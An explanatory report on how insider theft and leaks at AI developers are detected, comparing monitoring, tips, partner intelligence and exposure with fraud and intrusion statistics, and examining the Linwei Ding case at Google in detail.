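# How insider leaks and theft at AI developers are detected: internal monitoring, tips and partner intelligence

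## What insiders take, and how it comes to light

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold information that rivals and foreign governments want and that journalists would like to publish. Many of the people best placed to take it already have access to the company's offices and systems. Security researchers define an insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who misuses access that the organisation gave them. Detecting insiders means learning that such a person has copied or passed on something they should not have, preferably while the company can still respond. This is difficult because copying information leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing.

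Research on insider theft predates the present AI industry. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), a study from the CERT insider threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 29 cases in which insiders at US organisations stole intellectual property for a foreign beneficiary. Where the researchers knew the method, most insiders had simply used access they already had, and none had used malicious code or exploited a technical flaw. In 14 of the 20 cases where the researchers knew the time of the theft, the insider stole only during working hours. Theft that uses existing access during working hours looks much like ordinary work.

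### What there is to take

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training on enormous amounts of data. Anyone who has the file can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, cited an estimate that the file for OpenAI's GPT-4 was terabytes in size, and expected later models to be much larger. Staff use models constantly, but hardly any of them need to read the whole file, because a software interface can give them the model's answers without letting them copy the weights. RAND therefore advised developers to keep all copies on a few closely watched systems and to cut the number of people with access.

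Nobody can reverse the loss of the weights file. According to RAND, a thief who has it needs only computing power to run the model and the architecture (the model's structure before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the 2024 price of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Citing press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

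Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and results that help a developer build a model, including its architecture. Such a secret may fit in a few pages, and RAND noted that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Many people need access to these secrets, because researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster cannot work without the details. Secrets can also leak through recorded conversations. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Meetings in that room often dealt with proprietary research and technical progress. Prosecutors have charged the engineer, but no court has yet ruled on the allegation. A recorder of this kind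 would capture secrets without accessing any files on a company server.

People cannot unlearn a method, so this loss is permanent as well, but the damage depends more on who receives it. The recipient still needs data and a great deal of computing power to turn a training method into a model, so the method is valuable to a well-equipped rival and nearly worthless to an ordinary criminal.

Safety-relevant information includes security designs, the contents of tests for dangerous behaviour, and results that show what a model could help someone do. It may be one paragraph or a huge archive of logs. Security engineers and safety researchers need it, and outsiders increasingly do too. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an October 2026 arrangement that gives six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware,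 office space and access to internal systems. The developer can repair some leaks of this information by writing new test questions or, at some expense, rebuilding a security design, but it cannot withdraw a working recipe for a weapon.

These categories overlap, which causes much of the trouble. A person familiar with dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks. Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits to METR even under the new arrangement. On 1 September 2026, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. That story figures in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused".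 If the report was right, it could be both a hint about design for rivals and a warning for safety researchers.

### Theft, leaks, carelessness and disclosure

The insider's purpose matters as much as the information taken. When the theft is for a rival or a state, both the insider and the recipient have good reason to keep quiet. In 18 of the 29 cases that Collins and colleagues studied, a foreign organisation took part in the theft or knew of it. In the other 11, the insider made the approach, hoping for money or a job. In 27 of the 29, the insider tried to hide what they had done, for instance by logging in as someone else or lying in an exit interview.

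When someone leaks to the press, by contrast, the company soon finds out because the recipient publishes the material, though it may never learn who the source was. Careless employees don't mean to pass anything on. A researcher might send a document to a personal account to read at home, or discuss work over an unapproved app. If someone else gets hold of the material, the company may lose as much as it would from a theft.

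A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation. It is not a misuse of access, though a company may not see it that way. Employees have asked for more protection than the law gives them. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on a "right to warn", which Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the letter's four principles. One would let staff raise risks in public as long as they did not reveal trade secrets. Another asks companies not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, which would excuse some acts that a company would call leaks.

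The Information's story about Astra led to a dispute involving nearly all of these labels. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry and asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company's investigators saw that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher, and a week later it dismissed all three. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accuses them of violating policies on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising safety concerns, but does not call them the source of the story. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking anything to The Information and say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs; one of them was the technical contact for METR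 in an incident investigation. The person who spoke to The Information may still be unknown.

These acts can leave identical traces, which complicates detection. A log entry for a download looks the same whether the employee meant to sell the document, send it to a reporter, take it to a regulator or read it on the train.

### Six channels

A company can learn of an insider's act in six ways.

- Internal monitoring is automated recording and analysis of what staff and systems do, with analysts who follow up the alerts. An account suddenly reads a hundred times its usual volume of data, software raises an alert, and an analyst looks into it.
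- Internal review means checks by managers or auditors that do not start from an automated alert. In one of the cases from Collins and colleagues, a chemist resigned abruptly a few weeks after a trip abroad, and his employer decided to examine the laptop he had handed back.
- A colleague report comes from someone inside the organisation and concerns another insider.
- An external tip is information that an outsider volunteers: a supplier, rival, customer, journalist or researcher. Another employer in the same collection discovered a theft when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the company that was buying its secrets.
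- Partner intelligence comes from a government agency, cloud provider, security firm or other AI developer that collects such information as part of its work. A supplier stumbles on something odd, whereas a partner was looking.
- Exposure is discovery because someone publishes or uses the stolen material, or because the thief announces the theft. OpenAI's leak inquiry began this way.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. A leak counts as an external tip if a reporter calls the company for comment before publishing, but as exposure if the company first learns of it from the published story. OpenAI personnel found the conference-room recorder, which would count as internal review if they were doing a routine sweep. If someone merely noticed an odd object behind the television, the closest category is a colleague report, even though the finder was not reporting a colleague. In a third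 case from Collins and colleagues, a foreign competitor's technology advanced suspiciously fast and an employee reported a suspected insider, but it is unclear from the summary which came first.

### First signal and confirming evidence

Classifying a case requires knowing the first signal, which is the earliest information that led the victim to open an inquiry. This signal often differs from the evidence that later proves the case.

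Suppose that an engineer at an AI developer copies a full set of weights to a rented storage account on 3 March. The company's systems record the transfer, as they record thousands of others that week, and raise no alert. On 14 May a firm that leases servers emails the purchasing office to ask where it should send the invoice for the machines the engineer ordered. The developer has ordered no machines. Security staff pull the engineer's access logs, find the transfer of 3 March within a day, and call the police. (The case is invented.)

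The supplier's email is the first signal here, so the detection channel is an external tip. The logs are confirming evidence that establishes which account copied which file, and when. Nobody would have opened them in May without the email, and perhaps nobody ever would have. The inquiry would still have begun if there had been no logs, but it might have ended with an unexplained invoice and a denial.

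Public accounts of such a case would very probably still credit monitoring. A prosecutor needs the logs, not the email, to prove the copying, so the court papers will mostly discuss the logs. A chronological account also begins with the log entries of 3 March, because the transfer they record happened first, and a hurried reader assumes that those entries prompted the inquiry. The company would rather tell its customers that its security team uncovered the theft than that an invoice revealed it. Informants may want anonymity, and intelligence agencies usually want to hide their sources. People also use "monitoring" to mean both keeping records and noticing something in them, and in this case the company had only kept the records.

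In the chemist's case, too, the most memorable evidence emerged only after the investigation had begun. His employer examined his laptop because he had resigned so suddenly, and found a hidden file with a prohibited copying program and 44 gigabytes of unauthorised data. At OpenAI, the discovery of the device started the inquiry. Closed-circuit television footage showed the engineer near the conference room on several dates before that discovery, according to the Department of Justice.

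Organisations that rely on tips still need access logs, and they need to keep them longer than organisations that expect to catch insiders in the act. Collins and colleagues recommended keeping logs of access to critical files for at least a month, because most insiders who steal intellectual property do so within 30 days before or after leaving. But the supplier's email arrived 72 days after the copying, so a developer that kept its logs for exactly a month would have had no record to check it against.

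### Detection lag

Those 72 days are the detection lag, the time from the first unauthorised act to the first signal. Reports on computer intrusions call a similar measure dwell time. Detection lags vary widely. OpenAI personnel found the recorder about two days after it was installed. The employer that learned of the theft from a job applicant had been losing secrets for more than five years to a senior research engineer, whom the buyer paid more than $150,000. The secrets were worth an estimated $45 million or more. Published lags are probably too short, because they exclude thefts that nobody has discovered and because an investigator who misses the earliest act measures from too late a date.

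Late detection is especially harmful when model weights are stolen, because a thief with suitable hardware can run the model almost at once, without the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and can pass on identical copies. With most other stolen goods, a long delay does harm but leaves some remedy. Police can return a stolen car, and a competitor with a stolen formula has to build a production line before it can sell anything. Collins and colleagues point out that a US company that uses stolen intellectual property faces the same laws as the thief, though recovery becomes very difficult once the material is abroad.

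This makes a signal early in the lag far more valuable than a later one. Moving terabytes takes time, so a developer alerted during the transfer can still stop it. Once the copy is complete, the developer cannot get the file back, but it can still remove the insider before the next model is ready, close the route they used, and warn governments that the model is running where the developer cannot see it. That warning loses value slowly as newer models overtake the stolen one.

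## What case statistics show about who finds out first

An early signal is much more useful than a late one, so it matters which channel usually provides it. Too few cases at AI developers are publicly known to yield percentages, but investigators have counted first signals for years in two related fields, fraud by employees against their employers and intrusions into computer networks. The main results appear to conflict. Tips from people uncover far more fraud than software does, while companies now discover just over half of network intrusions themselves.

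### Frauds and intrusions

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body for fraud investigators. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. In each case, someone deliberately misused their employer's resources to enrich themselves. Of these cases, 90% involved stolen or misused assets and 45% involved corruption, and many involved both.

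The data come from an online survey, run from July to September 2025, in which ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, including how it initially came to light. ACFE accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. It could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses.

Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. No other method uncovered more than 5%. Automated monitoring of transactions and data uncovered 3%, and surveillance 2%. Tips also uncovered 43% of cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), and have been the most common detection method in every edition since the first in 1996.

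Tips come from employees and from outsiders, and the two channels work quite differently. Employees gave 55% of the tips and outsiders gave 34% (customers 21%, suppliers 11% and competitors 2%). Since tips uncovered 43% of all cases, employee tips account for about 24% of cases and outside tips for about 15%. Both estimates are rough, because examiners could name more than one source for a tip and 14% of tips were anonymous.

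Sorting ACFE's other methods into the same channels changes the ranking. Internal review, which includes internal audit, management review, document examination and account reconciliation, started 38% of the cases, more than either colleague reports or external tips alone. Automated monitoring and surveillance together started 5%. Notification by the police, the nearest equivalent of partner intelligence, started 2%.

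Much of that 38% would not carry over to stolen information. Reconciling accounts can reveal stolen money because the books no longer match the bank balance, but copying a file creates no such mismatch. An auditor can still check who has access to a file, or what someone downloaded before leaving. Without those four kinds of review, tips would make up about 70% of the remaining cases in ACFE's sample. That figure is not a forecast, since tips would have revealed some of the frauds those reviews caught, and others would never have come to light.

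Outsiders would also have less to notice. Fraud often costs a customer or supplier money, which gives them a reason to complain, but nobody outside an AI developer immediately loses money when an engineer copies a set of weights.

ACFE's regional figures suggest that automated monitoring's small share is not simply due to few victims having it. In Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and North Africa, and the region that combines Eastern Europe with Western and Central Asia, between 45% and 56% of victims had proactive data monitoring, yet automated monitoring gave the first signal in only 1% to 3% of cases. Monitoring may still do more good than these figures suggest. ACFE found that organisations with data monitoring tend to lose less and detect fraud sooner, and the study covers the largest case each examiner has seen, which will rarely be a fraud that software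 stopped in its first week.

The figures for network intrusions look different. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for clients, based its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. A year earlier, internal and external discovery were level at 43% each. Kutscher (2026), in Mandiant's summary, *M-Trends 2026*, attributes the change to better visibility inside organisations, though a different mix of clients could account for some of it.

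Many of the attackers' announcements come from ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them. The attackers made the first contact in 44% of those cases, because they have to reach the victim to demand a ransom. Spies and employees who copy files for a rival have no such reason to get in touch.

The two studies contradict each other partly because they group their cases differently. Mandiant's internal category includes any evidence an organisation finds for itself, so it does not separate automated alerts from employees who noticed something odd. Grouping the fraud cases the same way, by adding together employees' tips, internal review and monitoring, gives a total of about 67%, compared with Mandiant's 52%. Victims of fraud therefore discover it from the inside at least as often as victims of intrusion do, but rely less on software to do so.

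Outside intruders also differ from insiders in that they must first get into the network. According to Mandiant, the most common way in during 2025 was exploiting a software flaw (32% of intrusions), followed by phone calls that trick staff into giving access (11%). Many intruders then install malicious programs, most often backdoors that let them return. Security software is designed to detect such break-ins and programs, but an insider already has a working account and permission to read the files, so usually needs neither. Mandiant's 52% therefore probably overstates how well the same tools would detect theft by a developer's own staff.

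### When the insider takes information

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual count of data breaches that separates insiders from intruders. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,141 incidents of privilege misuse, in which someone intentionally abused access they already had. Investigators confirmed in 766 of them that data had reached someone who should not have had it. Those breaches made up just under 4% of all breaches in the dataset, down from nearly 8% two years earlier.

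This fall is weak evidence that insiders have become more honest. Verizon compiles its figures from nearly a hundred organisations, and Hylender and colleagues attribute some of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute and how well they can detect malicious insiders. The count can fall because fewer contributors are able to detect theft, even if insiders steal as often as before.

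Convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches in this collection, as when somebody emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33% and espionage in 4%. If a similar mix held at an AI developer, a channel that picked up every kind of misuse equally well would produce about fifteen convenience cases for every case of espionage, and investigators would have to tell them apart.

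The chapter on misuse does not break the cases down by who discovered them, but it does describe one control that worked. When an employee with access to the most sensitive data resigns or loses their job, the company reviews their recent activity on its systems. Hylender and colleagues report that this check caught numerous breaches in their data that might otherwise have stayed hidden until someone misused the material. This kind of internal review can catch insiders who take material on their way to another job. It does little to catch someone who stays, such as the research engineer in the study by Collins and colleagues who sold secrets for more than five years.

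Eric Shaw and Harley Stock, two psychologists who advised companies on insiders, reviewed research on insider theft for the security firm Symantec in *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011). They state that non-technical employees discovered most insider theft of intellectual property, unlike the other insider crimes in the collection at Carnegie Mellon's CERT centre. Their source is *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), a technical note by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues that Shaw helped write. According to Shaw and Stock, the Carnegie Mellon work used 50 cases that had gone through the courts. An earlier version of the model, which Moore, Cappelli and colleagues published as *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, used 35.

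Shaw and Stock's examples do not quite fit their wording, because they include discoveries by customers and police officers, who are not employees of the victim, technical or otherwise. In some cases coworkers reported suspicious behaviour. In others somebody noticed a former employee marketing a product much like the one he had worked on, or a customer told the company that a former employee had approached them. Sometimes the police found the theft during a related investigation and told a victim who had been unaware of it. The sensible reading is that people usually noticed these thefts before software did. Earlier slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006) support this reading, because they list "system irregularity" and "non-technical means" as ways insider fraud came to light, which distinguishes methods rather than job titles.

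On this reading, the finding combines colleague reports, external tips, partner intelligence and exposure. A developer can learn from it that technical detection came first in a minority of such thefts, but not which of the alternatives came first most often, because Shaw and Stock give no percentage for any of them.

The insiders left technical traces. In 54% of the cases they moved the data over a network, by email, remote access or file transfer, and the rest mostly used laptops or removable media. But 75% took material they had permission to use, which Shaw and Stock observe makes it harder to protect with technical controls. Monitoring tools have improved a good deal since these thefts, which took place before 2011, but the difficulty remains because a researcher at an AI developer who copies the code they work on every day still has permission to use it.

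Sometimes neither people nor software notices the theft. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned of the largest data loss in its history from WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it held a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016, about a year earlier.

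The agency's programmers developed and stored the tools on a network that had no system for monitoring users and no thorough record of server activity. Users shared administrators' passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying files to portable drives, and old data remained available to them indefinitely. All of this complied with the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA already had such safeguards on its main office network but had been slow to extend them to the separate systems that specialised teams used.

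Because the records were missing, the CIA received no alert in 2016, and investigators could not establish after the announcement what had been taken. They estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The developer in the invented invoice case at least had logs to consult.

The task force wrote that if the thief had worked for a hostile state and nobody had published the files, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same would be true of most of the data on systems of this kind. It also criticised the agency for missing warning signs about one or more people with access to classified information. Colleagues or managers might therefore have raised the alarm earlier, but they did not.

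The final versions of the tools, with their source code, were in a separate folder. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because it was better protected and partly because its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. The less finished code and internal documents that programmers used every day did leak. At an AI developer, model weights are more like the folder, while algorithmic secrets are more like the everyday code and documents.

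The public knows these details because of a prosecution. A redacted excerpt of the review became evidence in a trial over the stolen tools, and US Senator Ron Wyden obtained it from the Department of Justice, according to his office's statement, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity*. Most organisations that suffer such a loss never publish how they discovered it.

### How long each channel takes

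The fraud examiners also recorded how long each scheme had run before someone detected it. The median over all cases was 12 months. It was 6 months for frauds detected by surveillance, 7 for automated monitoring and 8 for account reconciliation. Tips, internal audit, management review, document examination and accident all had medians of 12 months. The median was 14 months for confessions, 18 for external audit and 24 for notification by the police.

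ACFE concludes that active methods, in which the organisation looks for fraud itself, can uncover it up to four times faster than passive ones. That figure compares the fastest method, surveillance, with the slowest, notification by the police. Surveillance was only twice as fast as tips, which account for far more cases.

Even this smaller advantage may not be due to the method. The figures are unadjusted medians, and different methods may catch different people. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 23 months for frauds by owners and executives. If cameras mostly catch people who handle cash while the police mostly hear about executives, surveillance would look faster even if it had no advantage against either group. The police can also detect only the frauds that a company has not already caught itself, and these tend to have lasted longer.

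The losses are harder to compare, because ACFE published two sets of medians that disagree. The highest median loss is $890,000 in its chart of detection methods but $500,000 in the statistical table at the end of the same chapter, where it is for frauds that the police brought to the victim's attention. The table also gives a median of $138,000 for tips, internal audit and automated monitoring alike, a figure that does not appear in the chart. The two sets may disagree because the table's counts add up to only 1,044 cases, well under half the sample. The lowest median is $66,000 in both, and the table lists it for surveillance. It is fairly safe to conclude that the police tend to report large frauds and that surveillance tends to catch small ones. The order of the methods in between is not reliable enough to use.

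Fraud also differs from the theft of information in how the damage builds up. Frauds that ended within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. A company that discovers a fraud after a year still prevents further losses. Each false invoice also gives someone another chance to notice the fraud.

Thefts of secrets tend to be short. More than two-thirds of the Carnegie Mellon cases that Shaw and Stock summarise lasted less than a month. An organisation can catch the copying in progress only during that time. Afterwards, the first sign has to come from a review of old records or from something the thief or the recipient does with the material. ACFE's durations of 6 and 7 months for monitoring come from crimes in which the thief stole repeatedly, so they don't mean that monitoring would take half a year to notice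 a stolen file.

Mandiant's median dwell time was 122 days for espionage and also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These workers are the closest thing to insiders in Mandiant's data, because the employer gives them their accounts. For a developer worried about a quiet thief inside the company, 122 days is a better guide than the median across all Mandiant's investigations, which was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier.

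These long dwell times make it harder to reconstruct a theft afterwards. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. The median dwell time in espionage cases was 122 days, so if the victims kept logs for only 90 days, at least half would have deleted the entries for the first day of the intrusion before discovering it. Intrusions lasted 393 days on average when they involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor hidden on network equipment that ordinary security software does not cover.

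### Which cases reach the statistics

All these studies count only detected cases that met some further condition, and those conditions favour some detection channels over others. An ACFE case has to be the largest that an examiner handled in the period, which leaves out frauds that a company stopped early. The examiner also has to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. This requirement probably raises the share of cases detected through tips, since a tip often names a person while an alert may identify only an account.

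Mandiant sees break-ins for which the victim wanted outside help. A company will very likely call if the police tell it that its data are for sale, but it may never call if its own staff spot an intruder within an hour and shut the account. The true share of internal discovery could therefore be higher than 52%, at least for minor intrusions, though the published figures don't show by how much.

The Carnegie Mellon cases include only those that reached a court. Shaw and Stock warn that prosecuted cases are probably more severe than average, because the victims felt they needed the law to stop the damage. They cite a survey in which only 28% of respondents had referred computer crimes to law enforcement. Fraud victims go to the authorities more often, but less than they used to. In ACFE's 2026 study, 54% of cases went to law enforcement, compared with 69% in 2008. Among the organisations that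 did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. An AI developer that depends on investors' belief in its secrets has at least as much reason not to report a theft or leak.

Undetected cases distort case statistics the most. Suppose that insiders at a group of companies commit 100 thefts in a year, of which colleagues report 10, monitoring reveals 5, outsiders report 5, and 80 are never detected. In a study of the 20 known cases, colleagues would account for half of the detections, even though they noticed only one in ten of the thefts.

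A channel's published share is d / D, where d is the number of cases the channel revealed and D is the number that all channels revealed. A security team needs d / N, where N is the total number of thefts, including those nobody knows about. If the example had 980 undetected thefts instead of 80, colleagues would have noticed one in a hundred thefts, but their published share would still be 50%.

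A channel's share can also change when its performance doesn't. If the companies in the example install better monitoring and it reveals 20 more thefts, D rises from 20 to 40, and the colleagues' share drops from 50% to 25% even though they report the same 10 thefts. Mandiant recorded a fall in the share of outside notifications from 43% to 34% in a year. This may have a similar cause, and outsiders may be warning as many victims as before.

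The undetected cases almost certainly differ from the detected ones. Each detection channel depends on some kind of evidence, such as a shortfall in the accounts, a malicious program, an angry customer or a published document. A case that leaves none is hard to detect and so is missing from the statistics. An employee who copies a file they have permission to access and gives it to a recipient who keeps quiet leaves little such evidence. If the Vault 7 files had gone to a foreign intelligence service instead of being published, the theft might not appear in any count. The available statistics are therefore least informative about the thefts that AI developers have most reason to fear.

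Each study's weight should depend on the number, age and relevance of its cases. Fraud studies cover the most cases, but of the crimes studied, fraud is the least like theft from an AI developer. The most similar cases are few and old.

| Study | Population | Leading channel | Relevance to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACFE | 2,402 frauds by insiders, the largest that each examiner investigated | Tips, 43% (colleagues about 24%, outsiders about 15%); the various forms of internal review add up to 38% | The culprits are real insiders, but missing money gives auditors and customers something to notice |
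| Mandiant | Network attacks that the firm investigated in 2025 | The victim's own discovery, 52%, without a split between software and people | A fair guide to outside hackers; probably too favourable for staff with valid accounts |
| Hylender and colleagues | 1,141 incidents in which insiders misused their access | No breakdown; reviews at resignation caught numerous breaches | Insiders and data, though convenience was the most common motive |
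| Shaw and Stock | 50 thefts of intellectual property that ended in court, all before 2011 | People, ahead of technical means; no percentage | The closest match in kind, but a small, old sample of prosecuted cases |
| CIA | A single theft of hacking tools in 2016 | Exposure, about a year after the theft | Close to a theft of code from a research network; a recipient who kept quiet might have left no signal |

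## Known cases at AI developers, sorted by first signal

Few insider cases at AI developers are public, but those few are more like the thefts developers fear than most of the crimes in the large studies are. The best documented by far is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files for almost a year before anyone at the company noticed. Google's security staff testified at his trial about what their systems had recorded and why nobody had acted on it, which companies almost never explain voluntarily.

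### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which widened the original charges of March 2024, he periodically uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal account on Google's own cloud service from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. By the end, the account held more than 1,000 of the company's files.

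Ding copied the files while looking for work in China, according to trial coverage by The Wire China, a news magazine. By early 2022 a recruiter had introduced him to six Chinese companies, with little success. In May he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. On 21 May he turned 129 files of notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Rongshu offered him the job in June, and by July he had uploaded nearly 600 files. He spent most of the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. In spring 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing very large groups of AI chips, and he did not tell Google about either company.

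According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems of purchased chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include a model. Like a training method, such documents are worth most to a recipient who already has a lot of money and hardware.

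The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* cited more than 500 files when the first charges were brought. At trial, prosecutors put the total at more than 1,200 documents, or over 14,000 pages, but claimed only 105 of them as trade secrets. More than nine in ten of the documents were therefore not claimed as trade secrets, and this mixture would have made the uploads harder to judge for anyone who had looked at a sample.

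### What Google's controls missed

According to the indictment, Google limited its most sensitive documents to employees who needed them, required two forms of identification to log in, and logged employees' activity on its network, including transfers to outside storage services. It also ran data loss prevention software, which inspects data leaving a company's network for signs of confidential material. Automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed login and door badge records.

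Limiting access made no difference, because Ding's job required him to read the documents. The data loss prevention software failed because Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, and then exported the notes. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated him, testified that this removed author identifiers, the name of the internal folder and other information the software relied on to recognise confidential documents.

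Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material to get around Google's monitoring, while the defence said he was keeping personal notes to remember his work. He had kept notes since his first day at Google, including a summary of a self-help book. His intent makes little difference for detection, because the software would have missed the copies either way.

Google also had a lot of data to search. Its logs captured about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and the software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. If that rate held throughout the period of Ding's uploads, the software recorded about two billion events, and his 1,200 documents made up roughly one in 1.7 million of them. On 21 May 2022, his 129 files would have been about one event in 46,500. An analyst could not have found the files by reading through the logs, and nothing flagged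 them.

Google's location checks failed more clearly. The company compared door-badge records with the internet addresses from which employees logged in. The indictment says this should produce an alert if, for example, an employee's badge opens a door in one place while their account connects from another. Such a mismatch occurred in December 2023, when another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States on the 4th, 6th and 8th while Ding was in China. The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch, although the internet address of Ding's laptop should have revealed his location.

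The employee with the badge was an intern. She testified that swiping in for colleagues was not uncommon after Google began requiring people to return to the office, and that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up. What she knew would have interested Google's investigators, but she saw the swiping as a small favour and had little reason to report it.

An outside firm also came close to alerting Google. In August 2023 Ding was applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, which asked him for professional references. He named a Google vice-president he had never met and gave an email address that prosecutors say Ding had created. A MiraclePlus intern wrote to the address to arrange a call and received a friendly reply. The day before the scheduled call, according to prosecutors, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop.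 It is unclear whether the call took place. If MiraclePlus had contacted the vice-president through Google instead, Google might have learned of Zhisuan about four months earlier.

### An alert, an interview and a closed case

Google's monitoring caught Ding once. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded 66 files from his work computer to a different personal account. Within six days, Google had noticed the upload and an investigator, Bradley Fuller, had called him in for a video interview. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that Ding might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

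The interview was on 8 December at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Badge records for that day showed Ding at work. Ding told him that he wanted the files as evidence of what he had done at Google, and that he neither had another job nor was looking for one. Ding then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed all copies of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case.

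More than 1,000 files were still in the other account. Ding then downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. The Department of Justice dates this download to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he had already signed the statement.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called the Google security team's work on this case "horrific". That seems harsh for the original uploads, given how they looked and how many others surrounded them, but fairer for the December inquiry. By then Google had a named employee, a confirmed upload to a personal account and an interview in which something seemed wrong. It also already had the logs later used to find the earlier uploads. An investigator who searched Ding's history on 8 December would have found the theft three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the secrets and while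 he still intended to return to California.

The alert led to questions about 66 files and whether Ding meant to leave. The only question about whether he had done this before was in a form that he filled in himself.

### How Google learned of the conference

On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. On one slide he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. The next day MiraclePlus published an account of the event with a short biography of Ding. The biography described him as one of ten people in the world who could build a platform of 10,000 AI chips and mentioned the one he had built at Google.

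Google did nothing for about five weeks, presumably because nobody on its security team had read this. According to the indictment, Google learned on about 29 December that Ding had appeared at the conference as Zhisuan's chief executive, but the indictment does not say how Google found out. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), reporting on the opening day of the trial, also says that Google cut off his access after learning of the presentation and Zhisuan. The Wire China adds that the information came from outside Google and that the sender is not publicly known.

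The first signal was therefore probably an external tip. If the sender worked for an intelligence agency or a security firm watching Chinese start-ups, it would count as partner intelligence instead. Exposure fits less well, even though Ding spoke in public, because Google appears to have acted on a message rather than on the published account.

About an hour after receiving the tip, Google suspended Ding's access to its internal network and searched his activity history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from the building's entrance and saw someone else scanning Ding's badge. At half past seven the next morning, Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he began deleting thousands of PDF files from his laptop, which Google did not lock for another half hour. The deletions achieved little, because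 Google had the logs and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later obtained the contents of both his personal accounts with a search warrant.

Ding had already resigned, with 5 January 2024 as his last day, and had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google referred the matter to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his house the next day.

The tip came 587 days, or about 19 months, after the first upload. Google could reconstruct the theft only because its records went back that far. If it had kept them for 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard, investigators in late December would have found only the 2 December upload. A check of the last month before Ding's resignation, when insiders who steal intellectual property are usually most active, would have had the same result. Ding had finished most of his copying almost eight months before he resigned.

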